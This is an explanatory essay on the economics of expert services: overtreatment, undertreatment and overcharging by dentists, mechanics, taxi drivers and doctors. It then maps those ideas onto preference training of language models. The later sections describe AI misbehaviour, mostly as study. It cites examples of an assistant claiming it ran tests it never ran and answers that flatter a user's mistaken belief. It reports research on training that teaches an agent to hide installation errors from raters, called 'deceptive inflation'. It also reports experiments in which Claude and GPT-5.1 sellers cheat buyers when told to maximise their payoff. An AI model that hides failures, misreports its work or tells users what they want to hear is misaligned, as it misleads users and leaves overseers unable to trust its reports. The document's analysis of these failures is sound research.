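On half the visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply. He appeared on some visits as a student in cheap clothes, and on others as a bank translator with a good suit and an expensive watch. The table shows how often dentists recommended a filling in each case.

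| | No mention of the website | Mention of the website |
|---|---|---|
| Student in cheap clothes | 17 of 45 (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Bank translator in a suit | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |

Mentioning the website made no clear difference. Dentists recommended a filling on 29% of visits when the patient did not mention it and 27% when he did. With 90 visits in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 13 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. When the patient mentioned the website, dentists billed slightly more for the diagnosis and charged for unnecessary diagnostic items on 18 visits, compared with 9 when he did not, but neither difference was statistically significant.

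Clothing had a clearer effect. When the patient did not mention the website, dentists recommended fillings to the student nearly twice as often as to the bank translator, although the translator looked better able to pay. Gottschalk and colleagues offer several explanations, including that dentists thought the man in the suit was better informed, or that they hoped to keep him as a patient.

In China, Currie and co-authors found that doctors responded much more strongly to a display of knowledge. As Gottschalk and colleagues describe the study, students with identical flu-like complaints were sent to hospital doctors, who received kickbacks on drugs bought at the hospital pharmacy. The doctors prescribed antibiotics to 39% of the students who showed that they knew about the inappropriate use of antibiotics, compared with 64% of those who showed no such knowledge. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen,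 Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the knowledgeable students were also treated less courteously.

Gottschalk and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of knowledge patients could show in each case. Anyone can learn in advance that antibiotics do not help against flu, and this holds for every patient. But whether a tooth needs a filling depends on the tooth, so a dentist may expect to be able to justify a filling whatever the patient has read online.

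Doctors who become patients should be especially well informed. A Swiss study from 1993, which Balafoutas and colleagues cite, found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because doctors may want different care or pay different prices. Later studies of doctors and their relatives as patients had mixed results. Chen and colleagues cite one that found less overtreatment of better-informed patients and others that found only limited effects.

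In a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese public hospital, Chen and colleagues gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95% of the time. Access lowered the share of patients who received any prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so the effect on users was several times larger.

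The doctors' decisions therefore moved toward the chatbot's advice, mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input. Total spending did not change. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether patients were better off, because some of the prescriptions they did not receive may have been appropriate and some of the extra tests unnecessary.

Greater knowledge does not reliably protect buyers in repair markets either. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a 2023 field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which customers did not get a better outcome when they had the opportunity to diagnose the problem themselves. Overall, buyers seem to gain most from knowledge that exposes the specific way the seller might cheat.

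### Customers with insurance

Even a buyer who could detect cheating may have little reason to look for it if somebody else pays. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested this with computer repairs. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes how undercover customers took identical computers, each with the same faulty memory module, to 61 Austrian shops. They all followed the same script, except that half said they had insurance for the repair.

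Repair costs were 80% higher when the shop knew the customer was insured, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Shops raised the bill partly by charging for more labor. The researchers asked 15 repair shops why insured customers pay more, and most chose the answer that these customers worry less about costs because a third party pays.

Nothing in the script suggested that insured customers knew less about computers, so the shops apparently responded to how closely customers would check the bill, or how much they would mind paying it. Gottschalk and colleagues review a later taxi experiment in Athens in which some passengers mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare. Drivers cheated these passengers more often, mostly by inflating the bill, which takes no fuel or time, unlike a detour.

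### Too much and too little treatment in the same visit

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) cites these experiments and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's survey as evidence of widespread overcharging and undertreatment. Overcharging recurs in taxis and computer repair, but the taxi rides and dental visits provide no evidence of undertreatment. All 174 rides in the first Athens study reached the destination, and the Zurich dentists saw a patient who needed no treatment. Gottschalk and colleagues ruled out a similar test for undertreatment because it would have meant withholding necessary care from a patient. Overtreatment appears in both the taxi and dental experiments, but their designs made it easier to find than undertreatment.

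Actors who only describe symptoms can test for both. In *Quality and Accountability in Healthcare Delivery*, Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) trained 22 people from local communities in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh as standardized patients, who present the same symptoms in the same way at every visit. They presented three cases: a 45-year-old man with chest pain that pointed to unstable angina, a young adult whose asthma had caused trouble breathing the night before, and a father seeking help for his two-year-old, who was at home with diarrhea. The actors made 1,105 visits, many to providers without medical training, who handle most primary care in the area. The providers did not know that the patients were actors.

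Fewer than 5% of the patients received only the correct treatment. Another 40% to 60% received it along with something they did not need, and the rest did not receive it at all. Overall, between 73% and 83% received unnecessary treatment. Unlike a buyer in the basic economic model, an Indian patient with chest pain could fail to get the necessary treatment and also be given useless pills.

Patients had few ways to discourage this. Private clinics charged more when the provider spent more time, asked more of the medically relevant questions and gave the correct treatment, but they also charged more when the provider gave unnecessary treatment. Das and colleagues conclude that the market rewards effort but does not penalize unnecessary medicine, which some patients may ask for.

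### Fraud, incompetence and low effort

An unnecessary filling looks the same whether the dentist misread the X-ray or wanted the money. The cause matters because better incentives can discourage fraud but cannot by themselves teach a dentist to read X-rays. In Schneider's undercover study of car repairs, mechanics often did both too much and too little. Balafoutas and colleagues quote Schneider's admission that he "cannot rule out incompetence" as a contributing factor. They add that an overly cautious mechanic might replace a part early to prevent a later breakdown.

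One way to rule out incompetence is to study a service that is hard to get wrong by accident. The Athens researchers chose destinations that were easy to find, and drivers always knew where to go. The longer routes did not save time, so drivers probably did not choose them to help the passenger. Incompetence would also not explain why drivers took longer routes more often with passengers who said they didn't know the city.

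Another approach is to vary something that should not affect the diagnosis, such as whether the customer has insurance. In the computer experiment, all the machines had the same fault, so a lack of skill should have affected insured and uninsured customers equally. A few shops wrongly advised replacing the whole computer, and Boing Boing reports that these cases were evenly split between the two groups. Incompetence may explain those few recommendations, but it cannot explain the 80% difference in cost.

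Gottschalk and colleagues review a more precise test that Lu ran in Chinese hospitals. The test patients differed in whether they had insurance and whether they said they would buy their drugs at the hospital. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only when the patients planned to buy at the hospital, where the doctors stood to receive a kickback. If the doctors had believed that the expensive drugs were better, or had wanted insured patients to have the best, they should have prescribed them wherever the patients planned to buy them.

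These comparisons show how much of the bad service changes with the incentive, but they don't explain the rest. The Zurich dentists all saw the same X-ray, so misreading it cannot explain why 38% recommended fillings to the student and only 20% recommended them to the man in the suit, though it could explain much of the 20%. The difference isn't necessarily due to fraud either. One of the reference dentists suggested that some colleagues might fill a student's tooth as a precaution because they doubt that he will come back for check-ups.

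Waiting times at the Zurich dentists suggest a financial motive but do not prove one. Dentists who recommended a filling could offer an appointment after 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others, which is consistent with dentists overtreating to fill empty slots. Practice owners, who keep the profit, also seemed to overtreat more than employed dentists, though this evidence was weaker. But incompetence could explain both the wrong diagnosis and the empty slots, since dentists who make mistakes may have fewer patients as a result. Gottschalk and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much, because patients tend to judge dentists by things like friendliness, but they could not exclude it.

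Researchers can also measure competence separately. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) used the German Automobile Association's inspections of garages and controlled for each garage's competence. It found less fraud where garages faced more competition. This method can separate fraud from incompetence only as well as researchers can measure competence.

In medicine, researchers can compare what providers know with how they treat an unannounced test patient. *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* refers to a large "know-do gap" in earlier work, meaning providers often know what to do but don't do it. This rules out ignorance as the cause but does not establish fraud, because a doctor may not bother to ask the necessary questions. A salaried doctor usually earns nothing extra this way but saves time and trouble, and the patient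 may not notice.

Many public doctors in Madhya Pradesh also ran private clinics, so Das and colleagues could measure the effect of effort separately from knowledge. They sent test patients with the same symptoms to the same doctors in both places. The public job pays a fixed salary, while income from the private clinic depends on fees. In the public clinics, the doctors spent an average of 1.6 minutes with each patient and gave the correct treatment 37% of the time. In their private clinics, they spent about 1.5 minutes more, and the rate of correct treatment was 15.6 percentage points higher. Overwork probably doesn't explain the short public visits, since the doctors spent much of the working day without patients.

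The doctors failed to give the correct treatment on 63% of public visits. About a quarter of those failures disappeared when the same doctors worked for private fees, so ignorance cannot have caused them. Ignorance might explain the remaining failures, but some might also be due to low effort that the fees did not correct.

Unnecessary treatment is harder to explain. It was also common in public clinics, where salaried doctors earned no fee for it, so profit cannot be the whole reason. Lack of training does not seem to be the reason either, because providers with a medical degree were 27 percentage points more likely than the others to give unnecessary antibiotics. Das and colleagues suggest that professional norms and patients' expectation of leaving with medicine may play a part.

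## What counts as undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging in a model's answer

Advice from a computer program can be a credence good too. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, gave 1,263 people an estimation task along with an algorithm's advice, and found that participants could not verify how good the advice was. According to a later version of the study, *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), participants had 60 seconds to guess the number of dots in an image, which held between 942 and 3,084. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges, where dots were sparse, so its estimates for the whole image were much too low.

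Participants who saw the patches and read how the algorithm used them followed the advice less. The 2022 paper reported that their guesses became markedly worse, while the later version found only that they did not improve. Other participants saw the correct number after each of the 16 rounds, and their guesses did improve. The later version no longer uses the term "credence good" in its title or abstract. Whether the advice is a credence good seems to depend on feedback, because people who learn the right answer can judge the advice from experience. Raters in preference training usually don't learn the right answer.

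*Information asymmetry, adverse selection, and large language models* (2024), a post on an economics blog, argues that language models are probably credence goods for most non-expert users. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, credit Biermann and colleagues with the idea and analyze two firms that can each offer a cheap, fast model or a slower, more reliable one. Because only some users understand a certificate of reliability, both firms may offer the less reliable model even when society would be better off if one offered the more reliable one.

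In most of this work the seller is a company and the buyer is its customer, so the seller can literally cheat the buyer. Many companies charge by the token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that a provider could bill the answer "Damascus" as four tokens when the model produced it in two, and the customer would see the same word. They propose charging by the character, which removes the incentive to inflate the count. A provider could also undertreat customers by sending hard questions to a cheaper model. According to *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026), a user who receives a poor answer cannot tell whether the provider skimped or the result was bad luck.

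Preference training involves a different exchange. The model supplies answers to raters, who respond with approval instead of money.

### Translating the terms

| In the market | In preference training |
|---|---|
| Seller | The model |
| Buyer | The rater, who chooses between answers, and the user, who acts on them |
| Diagnosis | What the model can work out about what the question requires |
| Small treatment | The routine answer, which is right for routine questions |
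| Large treatment | The answer that deals with the particular difficulty |
| Price | Approval, which the reward model turns into a score |
| Treatment cost | How rarely training comes across the answer |
| Markup | Approval minus that cost |

In the ibuprofen example, the advice to "take it with food" is the small treatment, which is enough for most adults. The warning about the interaction is the large treatment, and a lay rater cannot tell that the woman needs it.

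The cost of treatment takes more explaining. A radiator costs a mechanic more than a gasket, but a correct answer of a hundred words need not take more computing than a wrong one. The difference lies in how often the model produces each kind of answer while it is learning. The exact solution of the training objective makes this cost measurable. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by β gives

$$\beta \log \pi(y\mid x) \;=\; \underbrace{r(x,y)}_{\text{price}} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}}_{\text{cost}} \;+\; \text{constant},$$

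where the constant is the same for all answers to a prompt. The first two terms on the right have the form of a markup. The cost is high for answers that the starting model rarely gives, and the trained model favors the answers with the highest markup.

Suppose the starting model answers a hard question correctly 2% of the time and gives a convincing wrong answer 40% of the time. With β = 1, the correct answer becomes as common as the wrong one only if 95% of raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, 57% are enough. These figures describe the ideal result, but in practice the training algorithm can reinforce only answers it samples, so a very rare correct answer may never receive a score, even if raters would have strongly preferred it.

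Economists assume that a mechanic who earns the same markup on every repair chooses the right one, but if two answers have equal markups, the trained model gives them equally often.

### Definitions for answers, and six cases

An answer undertreats if it gives less than the question requires and leaves the user's problem unsolved. It overtreats if it gives more than the question requires and the extra time, worry or needless action outweighs the added benefit. It overcharges if it reports work that the model did not do, such as a search or a calculation. The standard is what the user needs, as judged by an expert who knows both the subject and the user's situation. These definitions apply regardless of motive, just as a filling can be unnecessary even if the dentist believed it was needed.

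Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and the model confidently names a dose three times too high. This is undertreatment, even though the child gets too much medicine, because the parent needed a correct dose and did not get one. "Overcharging" is more useful as a term for false claims about work, such as the model saying it checked the dose against a guideline when it did not. If the term also covered undeserved approval, such as a rater's approval of this answer for its confident tone, it would apply to nearly all undertreatment that raters miss, and the two terms would hardly differ.

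The clearest case of overcharging is a coding assistant reporting that tests passed when it ran none. If the code works, the user has what they needed, and the only fault is the claim of an extra check that never happened. If the code is broken, the answer also undertreats, and the false report makes the fault harder to notice.

Ten paragraphs in reply to "Can I freeze cooked rice?" are overtreatment if "yes" and a sentence about cooling it quickly would have been enough. The rater can see all ten paragraphs but may not know whether the user needed them. This corresponds to verifiability, the condition under which sellers in the market profit from overtreatment. However, some yes-or-no questions need longer answers. The ibuprofen question could be answered with "no", but the woman also needs to know why and whom to ask about an alternative. An answer that puts the warning in its eighth paragraph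 may both overtreat and undertreat her, as the Indian clinics did when they handed out useless pills but not the right ones.

Agreement with a mistaken self-diagnosis is harder to classify. Suppose a man with an underactive thyroid writes that he is tired because he lacks iron, and asks which supplement to buy. An answer that agrees and names a supplement undertreats him because it leaves the thyroid problem unsolved, and it also leads him to take iron he does not need. A better answer would suggest a blood test first. Buyers in the basic economic model have no opinion about what is wrong with them, so sellers cannot profit by agreeing. Users and raters often do have opinions, so a language model can also win approval by agreeing with them. The nearest parallel in the field studies is the patient who expects to be given medicine.

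A model can also make an error it cannot detect, for instance because researchers discovered a drug interaction after its training ended. The answer still undertreats the user, but the model is not cheating, just as a doctor who honestly misreads an X-ray is not cheating. The distinction matters because larger rewards for correct answers will not help a model that cannot produce them. One practical way to distinguish the two is to test whether the same model gives the right answer under other conditions, such as when a program checks the result or when the user does not hint at a preferred answer. Das and colleagues made a similar comparison when they observed the same doctors in public and private clinics. The test does not require guessing what the model intends, but it takes many trials because a single correct answer may be luck.

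Heavy hedging can be undertreatment, overtreatment or neither. If a user has a sudden, extremely severe headache, a list of twelve possible causes is undertreatment, because the user needs to be told that this is an emergency. An answer that gives this warning clearly and then adds a dozen irrelevant ones is overtreatment. But if the symptoms fit several causes, listing them and explaining how to tell them apart is a good diagnosis. Hedging is not overcharging, because it claims less knowledge instead of more.

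### Where the analogy fails

In training, raters do not announce how much approval a correct answer will earn, and the model does not set that amount. The prediction that self-interested sellers will choose equal markups therefore does not apply, but markups still affect the outcome because training favors the convincing answer if it has the higher markup. In this respect, training resembles medicine in which an outside authority sets the fees, and the developer, who writes the raters' instructions and chooses β, has a role like that of the authority.

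Raters also cannot leave a bad seller. In a standard comparison, they choose the better of two answers, so one wins even if both are wrong. There is therefore no reason to expect training to collapse as the market did in theory. The closer parallel is the version of the market model in which staying out is worth nothing to customers and everyone gets the small treatment. The seller is still tempted to undertreat but no longer loses customers by being untrustworthy. Users can leave, but only if they notice a problem, and usually after training is over.

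A larger difference is that the buyer's side shapes the seller. A developer uses raters' choices to form the model's behavior, whereas a car owner has to take the mechanic's character as given. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare giving an AI system the right goals to writing a contract that cannot cover every situation. In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examine the related economics of delegating work to someone with different interests. One reader commented that the "contract" with an AI system is best read as a metaphor for setting its motivation directly, in which case nobody would need a court to enforce it.

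If developers can reliably influence a model's motives, they have a remedy that no car owner has, because they could train the model to give the right answer even where a wrong one would please raters more. But the same influence makes raters' mistakes more harmful. An owner who pays for an unnecessary engine loses the money once, while an error most raters share can affect the answers every later user receives. Carlier and Davidson caution that existing economic models are brittle and describe situations unlike those that worry AI researchers. The laboratory finding that sellers' motives matter should still hold, and it becomes more important when the developer can influence those motives.

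The basic model also assumes that the seller always knows what the buyer needs. This assumption often fails for language models, and it matters most for liability. Sellers in the 2011 experiment could always solve the problem when the rules forced them to. A language model that lacks the right answer cannot, so penalizing errors may only teach it to refuse or hedge. Economists have begun to study experts who can misdiagnose. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) describes an experiment with experts of differing ability and observes that an expert who relies on a decision aid gives up a chance to signal competence. For a similar reason, raters may be less likely to approve of an answer that says the model needs to look something up.

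### Cheating without intent

Preference training can make a model behave like a seller who cheats on purpose, without any intention to deceive. It raises the probability of answers that score well, whatever the reason for the score. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for raters who see only part of a model's work.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. If the log does not mention one of the programs, the rater has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater considers hiding unlikely enough, training favors hiding. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that raters score the model higher while overestimating it more.

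Their other example shows what happens when raters are too suspicious. A successful installation does not appear in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed messages, which the rater dislikes reading. A rater who suspects that the assistant did nothing when the log shows no installation will still prefer the longer log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The model corrects an underestimate of its work, but the correction does more harm than good.

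Deceptive inflation includes both overcharging and undertreatment that a rater mistakes for good work. Overjustification resembles overtreatment, but its extra material gives the rater a more accurate impression. The extra material in overtreatment, such as ten paragraphs about frozen rice, may inform nobody.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two problems must appear if the model's actions fully determine what raters see, and the developer has unlimited comparisons but ignores that raters see only part of the work. The trained model must also look best to raters without being the best, and the truly best model must look worse to them. Because the trained model looks better than the truly best one but is worse, raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The same problems arise in direct preference optimization.

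Economic results that assume only that sellers follow their financial incentives can therefore apply to a model that does not intend to deceive. Results that depend on guilt, envy or promises are less certain to apply, because a language model may not have these motives or even imitate them.

### Language models as sellers

Two studies tested language models as sellers in the market game of Dulleck and colleagues, with four sellers competing for four buyers. Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, in single-round games. Erlei and Meub used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in games of one round and of 16 rounds. In both studies, some sellers were told to maximize their own payoff, others to care only about fairness toward the buyer, and others to maximize the total payoff of both sides. A fourth group received no objective.

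Without safeguards, self-interested Claude sellers always undertreated and overcharged, and those without an objective often cheated too. The two social objectives made sellers mostly honest, with some exceptions when one of the safeguards applied. With verifiability, sellers told to be fair still undertreated half of the buyers with large problems. With liability, sellers told to maximize the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time. This did not violate their instructions, since overcharging leaves the total unchanged.

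GPT-5.1 responded to its objective even more sharply. The table compares its behavior over 16 rounds with the students' behavior in 2011. In both cases sellers competed, but there were no safeguards and buyers could not recognize sellers from earlier rounds.

| Sellers | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Buyers' average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 2011 | 73% | 79% | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | Nearly 100% | 62% | 1.61 |
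| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 7% | 6.23 |

Buyers who faced self-interested GPT-5.1 sellers earned more than the human buyers, mainly because these sellers charged less. The buyers were also GPT-5.1 agents, and they did little to discourage dishonesty. They entered the market when prices were low enough, without considering which treatment the markups made more profitable for sellers. Among sellers with social objectives, those who maximized the total payoff set prices so low that they lost money on average, and those who aimed for fairness often overtreated buyers, apparently to even out the two sides' earnings.

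These experiments do not show that the models cheat people by default. The instructions called the two sides Player A and Player B, avoided moral language, told the model to find a strategy and pointed out that it had no legal obligation to solve the buyer's problem. A model that undertreats Player B under these conditions may not do the same to a patient. The objectives also came from the instructions, not from training on approval, so the experiments show how models respond to a stated motive but not which motives preference training gives them.

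Human sellers in Erlei's single-round game were more honest than Claude was without a social objective. Between 15% and 20% of them chose to overcharge, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four buyers. The difference was especially clear when both treatments had equal markups. In one condition, Claude was given data from earlier games between people and told to maximize the seller's payoff. Under verifiability, it set prices of 4 and 8 and always provided the small treatment, although the large one would have earned the seller just as much. Economists' assumption that an indifferent seller is honest therefore failed in this condition. Even if a developer made right and wrong answers equally rewarding, they could not count on the model to choose the right ones.

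Erlei also let human sellers hand over their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. Most did, and the most popular objectives were to maximize the seller's own payoff or the total payoff. Without safeguards, when buyers could not see the objective, 53% chose a seller whose model maximized the seller's own payoff, and 20% chose one whose model maximized the total payoff. When buyers could see it, these shares changed to 11% and 58%, and efficiency rose from 52% to 74%. Sellers who had made their own decisions also lost buyers.

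The sellers did not know that buyers might see the objective, so the experiment does not show whether they would have chosen one that favored buyers more to attract business. Buyers had good reason to trust the objective they saw, because the experimenters had given the model that instruction. A company can publish the values it wants its model to follow, but users have no comparable assurance that training gave the model those values.

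## What the reward learns when raters misjudge answers

The concern about preference training on expert questions rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward model learns perceived quality, which is how good an answer seems to raters.
2. On expert questions, perceived quality differs from true quality in systematic ways, because many raters make the same mistakes.
3. Training against the reward model finds the answers where the two differ.
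4. Training therefore favors the appearance of quality over quality itself wherever raters cannot check well.

Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest of them.

### What the reward model picks up from raters

An ideal reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns only raters' judgments, almost by definition, because its scores depend only on how often raters choose one answer over another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They divide the possible answers to a prompt containing a false belief into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average score if and only if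 the log odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind, are positive.

Real reward models also learn to reward features that raters did not mean to reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They then had people choose the better version and checked which version each of four reward models scored higher. The models' scores disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness.

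The likely cause is an imbalance in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it, and the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one had it. Raters may have had good reasons in many of those cases, since an answer with a list may also be more complete. A reward model that relies on the list instead of the completeness will predict most of the choices correctly, but it will also favor lists in answers that are no more complete.

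The first premise therefore needs correcting, because the reward model learns perceived quality plus whatever tends to accompany it. This makes the conclusion more worrying, but it also means that better raters would not have prevented all of these errors. Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version is rejected reduced the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Shared mistakes and scattered mistakes

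The second premise matters because mistakes that raters share affect training very differently from random ones. Suppose a model can give a plain right answer or a polished wrong one, and it starts out giving each half the time. If 20% of raters reliably choose the polished answer and the rest choose at random, 60% of all choices favor the wrong answer. If instead 4% of raters know the right answer and the rest choose at random, 52% of choices favor the right one.

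| | 60% prefer the wrong answer | 52% prefer the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | ln(60/40) = 0.405 for the wrong answer | ln(52/48) = 0.080 for the right answer |
| Right answers after training, β = 1 | 40% | 52% |
| Right answers after training, β = 0.1 | 2% | 69% |

With β at 0.1, odds of 1.5 to 1 for the wrong answer become about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the wrong answer 98% of the time. The second group of raters is barely better than chance, yet the model trained on their choices improves from 50% correct to 69%.

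Collecting more comparisons helps only if raters choose the right answer more than half the time. If they choose it 52% of the time, about 2,400 comparisons shrink the margin of error on that share to two percentage points, just enough to distinguish it from a coin flip. The majority of those labels would then favor the right answer about 97 times out of 100. If raters choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, the same number of comparisons would make the developer practically certain of the wrong result.

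These figures are illustrative. Real models choose among countless answers, and developers usually collect a few judgments on each of many pairs rather than 2,400 on one, so the reward model has to learn which pairs are similar.

Raters may well share mistakes on expert questions, because they can lack the same fact, such as a drug interaction, or hold the same common misconception. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for a fluent wrong answer among the common errors in preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions may also shift their judgments in a consistent direction, which the reward model would then learn along with their real preferences.

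Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement with a mistaken user. An answer that agrees may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena or with the thumbs buttons in a chat window. They conjecture this but did not test it.

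### What training does with the gap

A reward model that misjudges some answers would do little damage if training never produced those answers. The exact solution of the training objective shows when it does. Let *q* be the share of flawed answers that the starting model gives to a prompt, and let *m* be the average of exp(*r*/β) among the flawed or the sound answers. In this notation, the result that Shapira and colleagues derive for the change in the share of flawed answers is

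$$q_{\text{new}} - q \;=\; \frac{q(1-q)\,\big(m_{\text{flawed}} - m_{\text{sound}}\big)}{q\,m_{\text{flawed}} + (1-q)\,m_{\text{sound}}}.$$

The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is close to zero on questions where the starting model almost never gives a flawed answer, so training of moderate strength does little harm there, even if raters would prefer the flawed answer. The danger is greatest on questions where the model gives flawed answers about as often as sound ones.

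The exponential gives the most weight to the highest-scoring answers, especially when β is small. Suppose a user believes something false, and half the time the starting model corrects the user with an answer that scores 0. Otherwise it agrees, giving one of ten equally likely answers. Nine of them are smooth enough that 60% of raters prefer them to the correction, so each scores 0.405. The tenth is so blatant that 99.9% of raters prefer the correction, so it scores −6.9. The agreeing answers average −0.33, so correcting the user scores higher on average than agreeing.

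With very weak training (β = 10), the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, from 50% to 49.7%. At β = 0.1, it rises to 98%, because training discards the blatant answer and keeps the nine smooth ones. A developer who compared only average scores would have concluded that the reward model was safe.

Shapira and colleagues measured such gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply with "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from more samples increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The third premise thus held only for the minority of prompts on which the reward model scored agreement higher than correction.

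Training can also make mistakes harder to catch without making them more common. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, and raters accept 10% of its wrong answers, a share called the false positive rate. If raters cannot tell these convincing wrong answers from right ones, both get the same score. If training then removes all other answers, 10 right answers remain for every 9 convincing wrong ones. The model is now right 53% of the time, but the false positive rate has risen to 100% because raters accept all of its remaining wrong answers.

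### Raters who see only part of the work

The model of Lang and colleagues makes the difference between perceived and true quality precise. The rater sees some record of what an assistant did, forms a belief about what actually happened, and judges the average value of the possibilities. Let *J*(π) be the true average value of a model's behavior π, and *J*_obs(π) the average value that the rater perceives. Ordinary preference training maximizes *J*_obs. On each occasion the rater may overestimate or underestimate the work, and *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are the average sizes of these two errors. The exact definitions of deceptive inflation and overjustification compare a model's behavior with π\*, the behavior that is truly best:

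$$\text{Deceptive inflation:}\quad E^{+}(\pi) > E^{+}(\pi^*) \;\text{ and }\; J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$$

$$\text{Overjustification:}\quad E^{-}(\pi) < E^{-}(\pi^*) \;\text{ and }\; J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$$

Deceptive inflation creates a false impression, whereas overjustification corrects one at too high a cost.

Both failures can occur in the example of the assistant that can hide error messages. The assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. It earns 1 point for the driver and another 10 for a working CUDA installation. A failed attempt loses 5 points if the log shows the error and 6 if the assistant hides it. When the log mentions only the driver, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant stopped after installing it or hid a failure. The table shows the values for two settings that Lang and colleagues simulated.

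| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *CUDA works 50% of the time; rater suspects hiding with 50% probability* | | *CUDA works 10% of the time; rater suspects hiding with 90% probability* | |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

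In the first setting, the best behavior is to try the installation and log any error. But a log that mentions only the driver looks better to the rater (−2) than a log with an error in it (−4), so training favors hiding errors. The rater overestimates the value of hiding errors by 1.5 points on average, even though the rater thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not. Training would stop favoring hiding only if the rater thought the probability of a hidden failure was above five in six.

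In the second setting, the assistant should stop after installing the driver because the next installation will probably fail. The suspicious rater mistakes the short log for a sign of a hidden failure, so training favors attempting the next installation, even though it will almost certainly fail visibly.

A hidden failure is undertreatment that the rater may mistake for restraint. It would become overcharging if the assistant also logged an installation that it never ran. The hopeless attempt is closer to overtreatment, like a test that a doctor orders mainly to prove that nothing was neglected. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan and Emmons, a co-author of the paper, discussed how overjustification compares with costly signaling, in which people prove their quality by taking on a burden. The sender bears the burden in costly signaling, but the human bears it in overjustification,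 as the buyer does in overtreatment.

Emmons also sees a hopeful side to overjustification, since it shows that training gives the assistant some reason to inform the rater. Filan describes overjustification as a tax on being cautious. The right amount of caution is hard to find because the rater's belief about the assistant's behavior also changes that behavior. In the first setting, a rater with a fixed level of suspicion below 83% trains the assistant to hide every error, while one above 83% trains it to log every error, so the rater's belief is wrong in both cases.

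A lay rater who reads an answer about ibuprofen has the whole text, so nothing is literally hidden. Emmons told Filan that he also had in mind facts that an AI system can work out and a person cannot, as when a chess program looks further ahead than its opponent. The paper proves nothing specific about this case, but its results depend only on the rater's belief. A rater who does not know about the interaction believes the reassuring answer is good, just as the rater of the log believes nothing went wrong.

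### Separating what raters value from what they believe

A rater who approves the reassuring answer does not want to harm anyone's kidneys but wrongly believes the answer is safe. Ordinary training treats the approval as if it reflected only the rater's values. If developers knew what the rater believed, they could count the approval as support for the effect the rater expected the answer to have.

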